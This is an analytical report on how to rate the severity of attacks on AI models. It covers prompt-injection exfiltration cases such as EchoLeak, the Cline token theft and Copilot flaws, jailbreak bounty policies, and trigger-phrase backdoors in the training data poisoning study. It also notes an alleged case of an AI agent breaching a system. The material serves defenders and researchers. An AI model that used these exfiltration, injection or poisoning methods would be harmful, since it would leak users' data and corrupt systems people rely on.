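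It is hard to block every route for leaking data, because an assistant doesn't have to send email to do it. A request for a web page or an image can also carry information to an outside server. Check Point Research found a more obscure route in ChatGPT. OpenAI ran code for different accounts in isolated containers without direct internet access, but all the containers could reach the same internal software store, where one account could read a note left by another. According to TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages*, the researchers used this route to send email data from a victim's connected Gmail account to the attacker's session. OpenAI has closed it.

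What an attacker could take in that case depended on the victim, so the same flaw was much more severe for some users than for others. The attacker could take at least whatever the victim had told ChatGPT in conversation, and each connected app, such as Google Drive or Microsoft Teams, exposed more. Many people give AI agents similar access. In a 2026 survey by the security company Menlo, which TechRadar quotes in its Manus article, 36 per cent of consumers had given AI agents access to their email, 29 per cent to cloud storage and 20 per cent to financial accounts.

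The trifecta is a test for data theft, but an injection can cause other kinds of harm without all three conditions. If an assistant reads untrusted content and can approve payments, an injection could make it approve a fraudulent one, even if the assistant can't read private data or send information to the attacker.

### Microsoft's three rungs

Microsoft's classification for AI systems grades prompt injection by what the attacker gains and what the victim has to do. An injection is Critical if it lets an attacker exfiltrate another user's data, or perform privileged actions on another user's behalf, with no interaction from the victim. If the victim has to act, for example by clicking a link, the same result is rated Important. Microsoft gives no severity grade to an injection that only influences the model's output, and assesses it as a content issue.

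The table applies these rungs to three versions of the mail assistant. The model and the malicious message are the same each time.

| What the assistant can do | Worst likely result of an injection | Grade on Microsoft's scale |
|---|---|---|
| Summarise the message it is reading | A misleading summary | None (content issue) |
| Search the mailbox and show links to the employee | Theft of mail if she clicks | Important |
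| Search the mailbox and send mail without approval | Theft of mail, or false messages in her name, with no click | Critical |

The severity grade depends almost entirely on what the assistant can reach. This is sensible for a security team, because the company can usually find out its assistant's permissions but can't know how clever a future attacker's wording will be. An administrator who connects the assistant to another system can therefore raise the severity of an existing weakness without changing the model.

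The distinction between Critical and Important is weaker. Requiring a click makes an attack less severe because some victims won't click, and others may notice that something is wrong. But in February 2024 a researcher found a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that allowed an attack combining a phishing email with a prompt injection. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes how Copilot could retrieve sensitive information from the user's inbox and hide it in a link using invisible characters. The user still had to click the link, but could not see what the click would send. Microsoft fixed the flaw in July 2024. On the present scale it would be Important, although the click gave the victim very little protection.

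The lowest severity level is the most debatable. Barracuda, an email security company, described an invoice email with a hidden instruction for the assistant summarising it to add a false priority action about changing a supplier's payment details. This could lead an employee to wire money to the attacker, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*. The assistant only writes a misleading summary, which the employee then acts on. It leaks nothing and takes no privileged action.

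There is a case for leaving such a flaw ungraded. A person still makes the payment, and a fraudster could send the employee the same lie directly. But the employee has reason to distrust an email from a stranger and may trust a summary from her own assistant, so the injection gives the lie some borrowed authority. If she pays, the incident is a fraud with a measurable loss, and the company should rate it on that loss even though the underlying flaw has no grade. (Barracuda did not say how widespread the campaign was.)

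Microsoft's categories also overlap. Its classification has a separate entry for input extraction, in which an attacker gets a model to reveal what other users have typed. That entry is rated Important at most, even for Highly Confidential inputs. If an attacker steals a confidential prompt from a chatbot without the victim clicking anything, a reviewer could therefore grade the same theft as an Important input extraction or a Critical prompt injection, depending on how they describe the attack.

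### What sets the rating of a leak

The severity of a data exfiltration depends mostly on how sensitive the data is, how many people it concerns, whether the loss is confirmed, and whether it can be reversed.

Microsoft's classification for online services deals mainly with how sensitive the data is. Microsoft bases severity on "the impact of the data that could be accessed" and defines four classes of data:

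| Class | Definition | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Highly Confidential | Disclosure, alteration or destruction would cause significant business harm | Payment data, customer data, software tokens |
| Confidential | Disclosure, alteration or destruction would cause moderate business harm | Confidential source code, business account data |
| General | Business data not meant for the public | Postcodes not tied to a person, real-time location data |
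| Public | Data meant for the public | Open source code, announced financial reports |

For many ordinary flaws, the class of the exposed data corresponds to a severity grade. Missing access controls that expose another customer's sensitive data are Critical, while a flaw that lets an unprivileged user see non-sensitive data without permission is Moderate. The customer list attached to the leaked contract would be classed as Highly Confidential, though the contract itself might be only Confidential.

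These definitions measure harm to the business and to its shareholders, partners and customers, so the rankings can look odd when the harm falls on an individual. Real-time location is in the General class, below a product's release schedule, but for someone hiding from a violent former partner it may be the most dangerous data a company holds. Microsoft may have meant location data that isn't tied to a person, but it states that condition only for postcodes. It does allow case-by-case exceptions.

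The classes also don't reflect the number of people affected. Payment details are Highly Confidential whether they belong to one customer or a million. That is defensible when grading a vulnerability, since nobody knows yet how many records an attacker would take. In an incident the number matters, because a company with a million victims has far more people to warn and far more fraud to expect. But the number isn't enough on its own, since a leak of 100,000 business email addresses may do less harm than a leak of one patient's psychiatric notes. There is no agreed way to weigh the number of people against the sensitivity of the data, so a team will probably do best to record the class and the number separately and explain how it weighed them.

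The rating should also depend on whether a loss is confirmed or only possible. *The Microsoft Defender for AI Alerts*, a Microsoft blog post (anas_hadidi, 2025), describes an alert that is triggered when a model's answer contains credentials. Microsoft calls this "a potential breach" and rates the alert Medium, while warning that a successful theft can have severe consequences. Medium is reasonable for an alert, because the credentials may be fake or the person who saw them may have been allowed to. If an investigator then finds that an outsider has logged in with the credentials, the incident needs a new rating.

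According to Townsend (2026), in *First Agentic AI Data Breach Reported to Spanish Regulator*, Spain's data protection agency is investigating a reported breach in which an AI agent allegedly logged in to a system, found a vulnerability and gained access to personal data. This doesn't appear to be a prompt injection, since the agent was the alleged intruder. The allegation is serious, but its severity can't be rated on confirmed loss until the agency or the organisation establishes what was taken.

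One way to handle this is to record both the possible loss and the confirmed loss. For the mail assistant, the possible loss might be everything in the mailbox, and the confirmed loss one contract and one customer list. The final rating can rest on the confirmed loss only if the records show that no other data left the mailbox. Otherwise, the possible loss should stay on file, because a company shouldn't get a milder rating for keeping no logs.

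Rating tables seem to neglect irreversibility more than any other factor. An administrator can cancel a stolen password or software token within minutes, and a bank can replace a card, but nobody can make a leaked medical history private again or make a competitor forget a price. Even if a thief promises to delete a file, the company can't verify that no copy exists. Microsoft puts software tokens in the same class as customer data, which makes sense while a token still works, but a token that the company cancelled before anyone used it is a much smaller loss.

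### EchoLeak, a critical vulnerability

Researchers at Aim Labs gave the name EchoLeak to a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot (CVE-2025-32711). An outsider could send an email containing instructions that Copilot would follow when it later drew on that message to answer an employee's question. Copilot could then leak internal data, such as documents and chat histories, without the employee clicking anything. All three parts of the trifecta were present, and the attack reached the highest level on Microsoft's severity scale.

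The flaw has two published scores. Microsoft's is 9.3 (Critical), as listed in GCVE (2025), a vulnerability database that reproduces the official records. The score in the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), the US government's catalogue run by NIST, is 7.5 (High). Both scores use CVSS version 3.1. Under both, the attack is rated as simple to carry out over a network, with no privileges or user action required, a high loss of confidentiality and no effect on availability.

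The difference comes from two entries, scope and integrity. In version 3.1, "scope" records whether a flaw's effects extend beyond the component that contains it. Microsoft marked the scope as changed, while NVD marked it as unchanged. Microsoft also recorded a low loss of integrity, and NVD recorded none.

The formula combines a score for exploitability, which is 3.9 in both records, with a score for impact, which is 4.7 in Microsoft's and 3.6 in NVD's. With an unchanged scope, the two simply add up:

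3.9 + 3.6 = 7.5

With a changed scope, the formula multiplies the sum by 1.08, and CVSS rounds the result up to one decimal place:

1.08 × (3.9 + 4.7) = 9.288, which becomes 9.3

Changing only the scope in NVD's version would give a score of 8.6, which is still High. Adding the low loss of integrity raises the score by 0.7 to 9.3, above the 9.0 threshold for Critical. The attack is known for stealing data, but its Critical score depends on a judgement that it also altered something slightly.

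Neither party was clearly wrong, because an analyst could reasonably draw the system boundary either way. The effects stayed inside one system if Copilot and the documents it searches count as a single system, but they spread if the documents belong to separate systems that Copilot merely has permission to read. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), the Spanish institute's entry for the flaw, lists only the 9.3, so not every reader will learn that there was a choice.

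On the public evidence, EchoLeak harmed no customers. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May 2025, and Field Effect, a security company, reported no evidence of real-world exploitation and said customers didn't need to do anything. On 14 June 2025, three days after the flaw became public, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) recorded its exploitation as "none", its technical impact as "total", and the attack as automatable. CISA's format is helpful because it separates what an attacker could do from what attackers are known to have done.

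A lack of evidence of exploitation doesn't prove that none occurred, particularly for a product whose leaks can look like normal use. But Microsoft runs the service and was in a good position to look, and no victim seems to have come forward since.

EchoLeak has not been confirmed as an attack on customers, although some descriptions make it sound like one. The subtitle of the case study *EchoLeak* (2025) calls it the "first real-world" zero-click prompt injection exploit in a production system, which is fair in the sense that Copilot was a product in daily use and not a laboratory model. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) avoids this ambiguity by using levels of evidence. Level A is a controlled demonstration, and Level B is security-relevant behaviour observed in a real, unmodified system. Level C, which EchoLeak does not reach, requires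 a confirmed incident, such as a compromise outside the laboratory or an actual exposure of users' information.

EchoLeak was therefore a critical vulnerability, though it is not known to have caused a critical incident. Conversely, a flaw that needs a click is only Important on Microsoft's scale, but if one hospital employee clicks and thousands of patient records leak, the hospital has a critical incident.

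Later Copilot flaws show that even the vulnerability ratings don't follow one rule. The table adds one from August 2025, listed in STAR Labs' *Microsoft 365 Copilot's Business Chat* (2025), and one from June 2026, taken from Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026).

| Copilot flaw | Action needed from the user | CVSS score | Severity label | Known exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
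| CVE-2025-32711 (EchoLeak), June 2025 | None | 9.3 from Microsoft, 7.5 from NVD | Critical from Microsoft, High from NVD | None |
| CVE-2025-53787, August 2025 | None | 7.5 | Critical from Microsoft | None |
| CVE-2026-42824, June 2026 | Some | 6.5 | Critical from Microsoft | None |

Microsoft labelled the June 2026 flaw Critical, although its CVSS score of 6.5 is Medium and an injection that needs user interaction would be Important on Microsoft's own AI scale. The AI scale may not have applied, because the record describes the flaw as "command injection", which was Microsoft's earlier name for prompt injection but is also an ordinary software category. Or the reviewers may have thought that requiring user interaction offered little protection. Microsoft treats its tables as guidelines, and a reader can't work out its label from the CVSS entries.

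### Cline, a confirmed theft

A February 2026 attack on Cline, an AI coding tool, did involve a confirmed loss. Cline's developers used an AI bot to sort the problem reports that anyone can file in the project's public repository. On 9 February the security researcher Adnan Khan disclosed that text in such a report could misdirect the bot and let an attacker exploit a chain of further weaknesses. Eight days later, according to Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026), an unknown actor exploited the flaw and obtained a token, or digital key, for publishing new versions of Cline's command-line program.

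Cline's *Postmortem* (2026) puts the unauthorised release at 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on 17 February. The only change from the previous version was that it also installed OpenClaw, a separate AI agent. The developers had published a corrected version by 11:23 a.m., and they revoked the token. *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) reports about 4,000 downloads.

The four factors give a mixed picture. A software token is Highly Confidential on Microsoft's scale, and the loss is certain because the attacker used the token. The number of people or machines affected is less certain than the download count suggests, since one developer may install a program several times and automated systems install it too. Microsoft's threat intelligence team, as quoted by The Hacker News (2026), saw only a "small but noticeable uptick" in OpenClaw installations that day.

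The stolen token could be quickly revoked to stop further releases, but OpenClaw would stay on a developer's machine until someone removed it. Cline emphasised that OpenClaw is a legitimate open source project and that the release contained no malicious code. That makes the incident less severe, but installing an agent with full access to a computer isn't harmless when the computer's owner never asked for it.

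The vulnerability probably deserved the top grade, because an outsider could get the project's publishing rights without any action by the developers and could have used them to distribute a program that stole passwords. The incident was considerably milder because the attacker chose to install OpenClaw instead. A fair rating for the incident would be in the middle of the scale, with a note that the attacker's choice did much more to limit the damage than Cline's defences did.

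The attacker stole a key, and there is no sign that any customer records were taken. No public report appears to confirm a theft of customer records through prompt injection in 2026. Such thefts may have gone unnoticed or undisclosed, but for now the highest severity ratings for prompt injection are based mainly on what researchers have shown to be possible.

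## Why are jailbreaks rated differently from prompt injections?

Microsoft can give prompt injection its highest severity rating because an outsider can use it to get someone else's data, which a jailbreak usually doesn't allow. Suppose an employee persuades the company's mail assistant to write a threatening letter, which its safety rules forbid. The letter may frighten whoever receives it, but the employee hasn't read a colleague's mail or gained any new permissions. Microsoft would treat the letter as a content issue and give it no severity rating. If a stranger's email made the same assistant forward a contract, Microsoft could rate that incident Critical.

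### The case for separate treatment

The usual argument is that prompt injections can cross security boundaries, the lines between users, accounts or systems that access rules enforce, while jailbreaks typically don't. An indirect injection crosses one when a stranger's message makes the assistant use an employee's permissions for the stranger's benefit. In a typical jailbreak, the attacker is the user, so the assistant uses only the attacker's own permissions. Google's *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet*, a 2024 review of its payments for flaws in generative AI, says jailbreaks are excluded partly because they typically affect the user's own session, which makes it hard for reviewers to assess the harm to users.

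Microsoft (2024) argued that jailbreaks "should not have an incident severity of their own" and that severity should depend on the consequence of the whole event. If a model shows harmful text to one user, the incident is limited. It becomes more severe if the system could carry out automated actions as a result, or if other people could see the content.

Microsoft sensibly grades both jailbreaks and prompt injections by their consequences. Their ratings differ because a jailbreak usually ends with text shown to the person who asked for it.

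A jailbreak also adds little danger if the model's harmful instructions are no better than those in a library book. Google (2023) put the answer to a harmful question out of scope if the answer was already online. Microsoft's content category for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons likewise covers only information "not readily available publicly". This reason for a lower rating wouldn't apply to a stolen contract, which is valuable to the thief because it isn't on the internet.

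However, this argument covers only some jailbreaks. A model can collect scattered public facts and explain them to someone who couldn't have put them together alone. Microsoft's "Malicious Uses" category allows for this by including content that significantly reduces the effort, expertise or resources a harmful activity requires. The public availability of information is therefore a good reason to rate a particular jailbreak low, but not to leave all jailbreaks unrated.

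Another argument for treating jailbreaks differently is that they are hard to handle in a bounty program. A software company can usually fix an ordinary flaw by changing the code, but Google warned that a model may have an infinite number of possible jailbreaks and that stopping them all may be infeasible. Google pays the first person to report a flaw, and its reviewers can't easily decide whether two differently worded jailbreaks are the same one. They also can't always reproduce a report, because a model may respond differently to the same input, so they may not know whether the report is mistaken or describes something that happens about once in a hundred attempts.

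Filters reduce models' vulnerability to jailbreaks but don't eliminate it. Anthropic trained its first Constitutional Classifiers, which are filters, on examples generated from a written set of rules. They cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86 per cent to 4.4 per cent, according to the company's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers*.

These difficulties affect how a company fixes jailbreaks and pays for reports of them, but they have little to do with severity. A weakness that nobody can fully fix may well be more dangerous than one with a simple patch. Prompt injection has no complete fix either, but a vendor can at least block the route through which data leaves. With a jailbreak, the harmful result is the text, so the vendor has to stop the model from producing it or the user from seeing it, and both require a person or a filter to judge what the text means.

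### Objections to the boundary argument

A jailbreak can harm people who have never used the system. If a model gives a user real help with a biological weapon, other people are at risk even though no account boundary has failed. Governments can take jailbreaks seriously too. In June 2026, a jailbreak of an Anthropic model triggered a response from the US government (Willison, 2026), although Anthropic described the incident as "a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak".

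Defenders of separate treatment can reply that jailbreaks need their own scale rather than a lower place on the security scale. This is convincing for dangerous information, because the damage depends on what the user does later and doesn't fit under confidentiality, integrity or availability. A separate scale could measure how dangerous the subject is, how much the answer adds to what is already public, and whether the technique works for one question or for hundreds. A jailbreak at the top of that scale could get as fast a response as a Critical injection.

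Neither Microsoft nor Google publishes severity grades of this kind. Google said in 2024 that it would give researchers grants to explore jailbreaks, partly to learn how to classify their impact, but the rules it announced in October 2025 still direct jailbreak reports to in-product feedback tools. Separate treatment therefore often means no severity rating. A security manager with a single list of urgent work may put every graded flaw ahead of every ungraded one, giving jailbreaks the lower priority that separate grades were supposed to avoid.

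Agents with tools are a harder case because they can take forbidden actions as well as write forbidden text. If the employee gets the mail assistant to send her threatening letter to 500 customers, the company has to deal with the customers who received it as well as the letter itself. A coding agent could do more harm. In an example from 0DIN, Mozilla's bug bounty program for generative AI, a user gets a coding assistant to run code that attacks other organisations' systems.

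A separate jailbreak scale doesn't help much when a jailbroken assistant acts without authority on another party's systems or data, because security scales already cover intrusions. Microsoft's 2024 rule works better because it bases the rating on the consequence. A team should therefore rate these incidents on the security scale, and it can still record "jailbreak" as the method.

Both attacks also exploit much the same weakness, which is that a model can't reliably enforce its rules against cleverly written text from a user or a document. 0DIN's entry for prompt injection cites MITRE ATLAS catalogue codes for both injection and jailbreaks. Microsoft lists unauthorised data access and data exfiltration among the risks of a jailbreak.

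But attacks with the same cause can still need different severity scales. A hospital might fit the same faulty lock to its stationery cupboard and its drug store, yet a break-in at the drug store would be more serious. The shared cause matters more for triage than for severity ratings. If a prompt overrides the model's rules when a user types it, an engineer should check whether it also works in an incoming email. A company that rejects the original report as an out-of-scope jailbreak may never check.

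### What the bounty programs accept and pay

Bounty rules show how companies apply these arguments. But a payment also reflects how hard a flaw is to find and how much the company wants to know about it, so the rules aren't severity scales.

Google's AI Vulnerability Reward Program, announced in October 2025, pays for reports of flaws that can harm victims. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* reports that the program covers attacks that modify a victim's account or data, leak sensitive information, or cause a persistent loss of service, but excludes prompt injections and jailbreaks. Google probably excludes only the injections that change what a model writes and nothing else, because OODA Loop's *Google’s AI bounty program pays bug hunters up to $30K* includes two injections among Google's examples of qualifying flaws. One makes Google Home unlock a door,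 and the other sends a summary of the victim's email to the attacker.

For flagship products such as Search and the Gemini apps, Google pays up to $20,000 for reports of attacks that modify a victim's account or data and up to $15,000 for reports of attacks that steal sensitive data. Bonuses can bring the total to $30,000, according to TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties*. Microsoft, by contrast, gives data theft and privileged actions the same grade.

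*How we're securing the AI frontier* (Kotsovinos and Flynn, 2025) explains why Google wants content problems reported through its products instead. The feedback function records the model version and the user's context, which the safety teams need to diagnose the behaviour and retrain the model. This is a good reason to use a different form, but it doesn't explain why a serious jailbreak should earn no reward.

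OpenAI's public Security Bug Bounty takes reports of access to data or features beyond a user's permissions (OpenAI, 2026). In March 2026, OpenAI launched a public Safety Bug Bounty for abuse and safety risks, including those that don't meet its criteria for a security vulnerability. The safety program accepts prompt injections in which a third party hijacks a victim's agent, but excludes jailbreaks. OpenAI's examples are jailbreaks that produce rude language or information easily found with a search engine. The top payment is $7,500, according to Briefly's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*.

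OpenAI places third-party injection in its safety program, while Microsoft grades it as a security vulnerability, so a researcher can't assume that "safety" means content and "security" means stolen data. OpenAI's two teams may also transfer reports between the programs.

OpenAI requires a third-party injection to work at least 50 per cent of the time. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a critique on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that this is far too high, since a flaw can cause substantial damage even if it works only once. The objection is right about severity, because an injection that succeeds one time in ten will still hijack about 100 agents if it reaches 1,000 people. The threshold makes more sense as a way to filter out reports that reviewers can't reproduce. According to the critique, OpenAI had rewarded only six reports, and recent payments averaged $250,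 the minimum. The critique's most likely explanation was that OpenAI's systems were already mostly robust, though the company might also be keeping payments down.

OpenAI does pay for some jailbreaks in private campaigns. According to the critique, one campaign offered $25,000 for a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.5 to answer all five of OpenAI's biological safety questions in one product, Codex Desktop. Applicants needed relevant experience and had to sign a non-disclosure agreement.

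Through its standing *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*, Anthropic pays for universal jailbreaks that get past its Constitutional Classifiers. It defines these as general techniques that reliably produce forbidden answers whatever the question, and considers them the jailbreaks most likely to enable real-world harm. The maximum payment rose from $15,000 in August 2024 to $25,000 in May 2025 and is now $35,000, according to the critique.

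OpenAI and Anthropic avoid much of Google's practical difficulty by restricting their bounties to universal jailbreaks and testing each one on a fixed set of questions. Reviewers can check whether the model answered the questions, and duplicates should be rarer because few techniques will be broad enough to pass.

| Program | Accepts | Excludes | Pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Injections with a security impact on other users | Injections that affect only the attacker; most content issues | Up to $30,000 in an invited Copilot round in early 2026 |
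| Google | Attacks that alter a victim's account or data, leak sensitive data or steal a model | Jailbreaks and other content issues | Up to $20,000, or $30,000 with bonuses |
| OpenAI, public safety program | Third-party injections; other harmful actions by agents | Jailbreaks | Up to $7,500 |
| OpenAI, private biology campaign | Universal jailbreaks that pass all five questions | Narrower jailbreaks | $25,000 |
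| Anthropic | Universal jailbreaks that get past its classifiers | Narrower jailbreaks | Up to $35,000 |
| 0DIN | Flaws in six categories, including prompt injection and disclosure of weights | No exclusions in its severity list | No amounts in its severity list |

Anthropic's maximum reward for a jailbreak is higher than the Google and Microsoft maximums cited here for a prompt injection. That is difficult to reconcile with the idea that jailbreaks are inherently minor. It doesn't prove that Anthropic considers a universal jailbreak worse than a data theft, since such a jailbreak may just be harder to find.

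Most AI companies have no comparable rules. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (2025) found that 16 per cent of vendors specified which AI issues were in or out of scope. Another 44 per cent didn't mention AI in their policies, and 39 per cent either dismissed AI reports or had no way to receive them. Yet most of the real incidents in the study involved content safety, where a jailbreak's effects are most likely to appear.

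### The severity lists of 0DIN and Tenable

0DIN gives each category of flaw a severity, and doesn't put jailbreaks on a separate track.

| 0DIN category | Severity |
|---|---|
| Prompt extraction (revealing the system prompt) | Low |
| Prompt injection | Low to High |
| Interpreter jailbreak (misusing a model's ability to run code or tools) | Medium |
| Unbounded consumption (overloading the system) | Medium |
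| Content manipulation, including poisoned training data | High |
| Disclosure of weights and layers | Severe |

An ordinary jailbreak seems to fall under prompt injection, which 0DIN defines broadly enough to include overriding a model's safety mechanisms. The range from Low to High is reasonable for a category this wide, since some of these attacks produce a rude poem and others reveal a customer's billing history. A range would also make more sense than the fixed Medium rating for an interpreter jailbreak, because 0DIN's own example is an attack on third parties.

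The security company Tenable appears to reverse the usual order. Its documentation for Tenable AI Exposure, which alerts businesses about their use of AI, lists a malicious jailbreak as Critical and an attempted prompt injection as High.

This is partly because Tenable is comparing a jailbreak with a mere attempt at injection. It also rates confirmed leaks of credentials and full theft of personal or payment data as Critical, so an injection with those results would presumably be Critical too. In a separate table for detection rules, Tenable lists a confirmed prompt injection and an attempted malicious jailbreak as High. That still treats jailbreaks a little more seriously, since an attempt at one ranks level with a confirmed case of the other. (Customers can set their own severities for those rules.)

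Tenable and Microsoft also assess different things. Microsoft grades flaws in its own products by what an attacker could do to other users, while Tenable bases its ratings on the expected security risk to the customer's business. An employee who deliberately bypasses an AI system's safeguards may put that business at risk even if the first result is only text, because she may try to access company data next. The word "malicious" also matters, because Tenable rates harmless prompt misuse as Low.

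Even so, a Critical rating is hard to justify without a consequence. Tenable describes a Critical finding as "a clear and active threat with severe consequences", and a threatening letter that nobody sends has had no consequences. An analyst who receives such an alert should quickly find out what the user did next and rate the incident on that.

Tenable's risk ratings for users also overlap, though this is a smaller problem. Tenable rates a user High risk for attempting a malicious jailbreak and Medium risk for unsuccessfully probing for restricted output, so a failed jailbreak could fit either rating.

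### The dispute over Copilot

The boundary argument was publicly disputed in January 2026. According to TecnetOne's *Copilot and Prompt Injection Security Flaws or AI Limitations*, the cybersecurity engineer John Russell said he had found four security issues in Microsoft Copilot, including injections that exposed the system prompt and a way round the restrictions on which file types users could upload. Microsoft decided that the issues didn't qualify as vulnerabilities.

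Mynavi News' *AIの脆弱性とは何か、Microsoftとセキュリティ研究者の間で論争に* (2026), a Japanese summary of a report by the news site BleepingComputer, quotes Microsoft's possible reasons for ruling a case out of scope: the attack crosses no security boundary, its effects are limited to the environment of the person who ran it, or it reveals only low-privilege information. Researchers argued that a real risk is a vulnerability whether or not it crosses a boundary. Some saw the flaws as vulnerabilities caused by poor input checking, but thought it inappropriate to press Microsoft over each case. The two sides did not settle the dispute, which BleepingComputer attributed to differences in definitions and perspective.

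Microsoft was consistent about the system prompt, which its published classification excludes. The upload restriction is less clear because its purpose matters. Bypassing it harms nobody else if it only limited what users could do in their own sessions, but if it kept dangerous files away from shared systems, the bypass weakened a security boundary even if nobody had yet used it to do damage.

A vendor can also reject a report because another safeguard should have dealt with the problem. In 2025 Tenable reported an injection in GitHub Copilot Chat, a coding assistant. According to Tenable's *Github Copilot Chat Prompt Injection via Filename*, the vendor didn't consider it a security issue because it believed a feature called Workspace Trust should mitigate it. But that safeguard may not prevent harm if users routinely trust projects without checking them.

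The Hacker News' *Microsoft Copilot for Word Can Copy Hidden Prompts Into New Documents* (2026) describes a July 2026 demonstration by Håkon Måløy in which instructions in one document made Copilot halve every financial figure in a report. Copilot also copied the instructions into the report, and when Måløy used that report as a source for another, the new figures were wrong too. The attack works only when a user drafts or edits with Copilot and the malicious document is among the sources. Måløy didn't report any attacks on real users.

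Here the user is the victim. An outsider who gets a document into her files can falsify her work, which is an ordinary loss of integrity, and the damage isn't confined to the attacker's own session. None of the reasons Microsoft gave in January clearly applies. But if the attack halves a figure in her draft, Microsoft could treat that as mere influence on the model's output, which it doesn't grade, even though a decision based on that figure might cost a company far more than a leaked email would.

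Microsoft confirmed the behaviour on 31 March and deployed two mitigations, but Måløy said the same class of attack still worked on 28 July, 144 days after he reported it. The Hacker News found no separate Microsoft advisory and no CVE entry, the public identifier for a known flaw.

Microsoft did treat a Copilot data leak as a vulnerability the following month. TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions* reported that the security company Varonis had found a chain of flaws, called CoSnitch, through which Copilot could leak sensitive data. CoSnitch has the identifier CVE-2026-24301, and Microsoft patched it on its own servers. A customer who tracked Copilot's flaws through CVE records could have learned about CoSnitch, but not about the halved figures.

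## How severe are model poisoning and model extraction?

In the attack that halved the figures in a Copilot report, the malicious instructions were in documents and did not change the underlying model, so the user could have ended the attack by deleting those documents. Model poisoning is harder to undo because the attacker changes the model itself, which can keep misbehaving long after the planted documents are gone. In model extraction, the attacker copies the model without changing it, and the owner may notice only an unusual number of questions.

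### How a hidden trigger works

A language model learns by predicting the next token in its training text and adjusting its weights when it predicts badly. If a rare phrase appears in a few hundred training documents, and the same kind of text follows it every time, the model will learn that connection. The phrase is a trigger, and researchers call the behaviour it sets off a backdoor. Since the phrase rarely occurs in ordinary writing, the backdoor has little effect on the model's other answers.

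A backdoor that activates only on a trigger phrase is hard to find by testing. An engineer can ask the model thousands of questions and get good answers to all of them if none contains the phrase. Even a close guess may not reveal the backdoor. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tried phrases that closely resembled the real trigger, and their poisoned models mostly behaved normally.

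Microsoft's *Threat Modeling AI/ML Systems and Dependencies*, a guide for engineers, calls data poisoning the greatest security threat in machine learning because there are no standard ways to detect or prevent it and developers depend on public data that nobody has checked. These reasons mostly concern likelihood and detection, so a security team can't use them to judge how severe a particular poisoning is.

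To judge how severe the poisoning is, the team needs to know what the trigger does and who can set it off. Suppose messages planted in a mail assistant's training data make it describe any invoice containing a certain phrase as already approved. The attacker only has to send an invoice with that phrase, and an employee who asks for a summary, as they normally would, may well pay it. The poisoning would be less severe if the trigger worked only when the attacker typed it into a chatbot and did nothing but remove the chatbot's restrictions, since all that effort would only give the attacker a jailbreak for their own use.

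Microsoft's original rules for AI flaws, from 2023, made roughly this distinction. They put poisoning that affected only the attacker out of scope and gave a higher severity to poisoning that could affect other users. In December 2024 Microsoft offered up to $30,000 for a Critical poisoning flaw in Copilot and up to $12,000 for an Important one. It ended those awards in September 2025, when it dropped the category.

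### What makes a poisoning worse

Poisoning is often discovered late because the attacker plants the text before training, the developer may release the model months afterwards, and the trigger may not appear in anyone's input for months after that. If the company learns of the backdoor a year after installing the assistant, any answer from that year could have been affected. If it knows the trigger, it can search its records for the phrase and check what the assistant did each time. Otherwise, it knows that the assistant is sometimes unreliable, but not under what conditions.

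A poisoned model can also affect a very large number of people, because companies seldom train a model from scratch. They usually adapt one that a bigger developer has trained. Marshall and colleagues describe an attack on a public collection of models as poisoning the well for everyone who uses it. A company whose mail assistant runs on a poisoned model may be one of thousands of victims, and it probably can't repair the model on its own.

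Then there is the repair. An engineer can delete a malicious email in a second, but can't delete one document's influence from a finished model. The developer could go back to a version that predates the tampering, if it kept one, or train a new model without the bad documents, which is slow and expensive for a large model. A cheaper option is to continue training on clean text and hope that the backdoor fades. When Souly and colleagues tried this on one backdoor, the trigger slowly became less effective, at a rate that varied with how they had mixed the poisoned text into the training data. They had too few cases to explain the variation. (If someone has identified the trigger, a filter that blocks the phrase will reduce the danger in the meantime.)

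Under the OWASP method that takes the highest of five impact ratings, repair costs alone could make a poisoning incident severe, even if nobody had used the backdoor. That rating seems right for a company that has to withdraw a product, but it would be misleading for the product's users, who may have lost nothing.

0DIN rates all such manipulation High. In its example, an attacker hides instructions in public text, a developer trains a model on that text, and a secret phrase then makes the model write code that attacks visitors to a web page. High is a fair rating for that example, and perhaps too low if the page is popular. It is too high for a trigger that only makes the model produce a paragraph of nonsense. Researchers have studied this kind of trigger most carefully.

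### The 250-document study

Souly and colleagues, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, studied how much text an attacker would have to plant in a model's training data. Earlier researchers had assumed a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1 per cent. Developers train larger models on more text, so under that assumption an attacker would have to plant more to poison them, and the largest models would be the safest.

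They trained models of four sizes from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (weights). Each size was trained on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule of thumb, and the two smallest were also trained on half and double that amount in separate runs. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data, each containing ordinary text, then the trigger, then gibberish. They trained three models for each combination, 72 in total.

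The poisoned models were meant to produce gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. The researchers measured this with perplexity, which is higher when text is less predictable, and counted the attack as a success if perplexity rose by more than 50 after the trigger. The attack didn't work with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 the rise was over 200 by the end of training for every size of model.

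For the 13-billion-parameter model, 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens out of 260 billion, or 0.00016 per cent. One person could write that many web pages. Under the older assumption of 0.1 per cent, an attacker would have needed to plant 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of the same average length.

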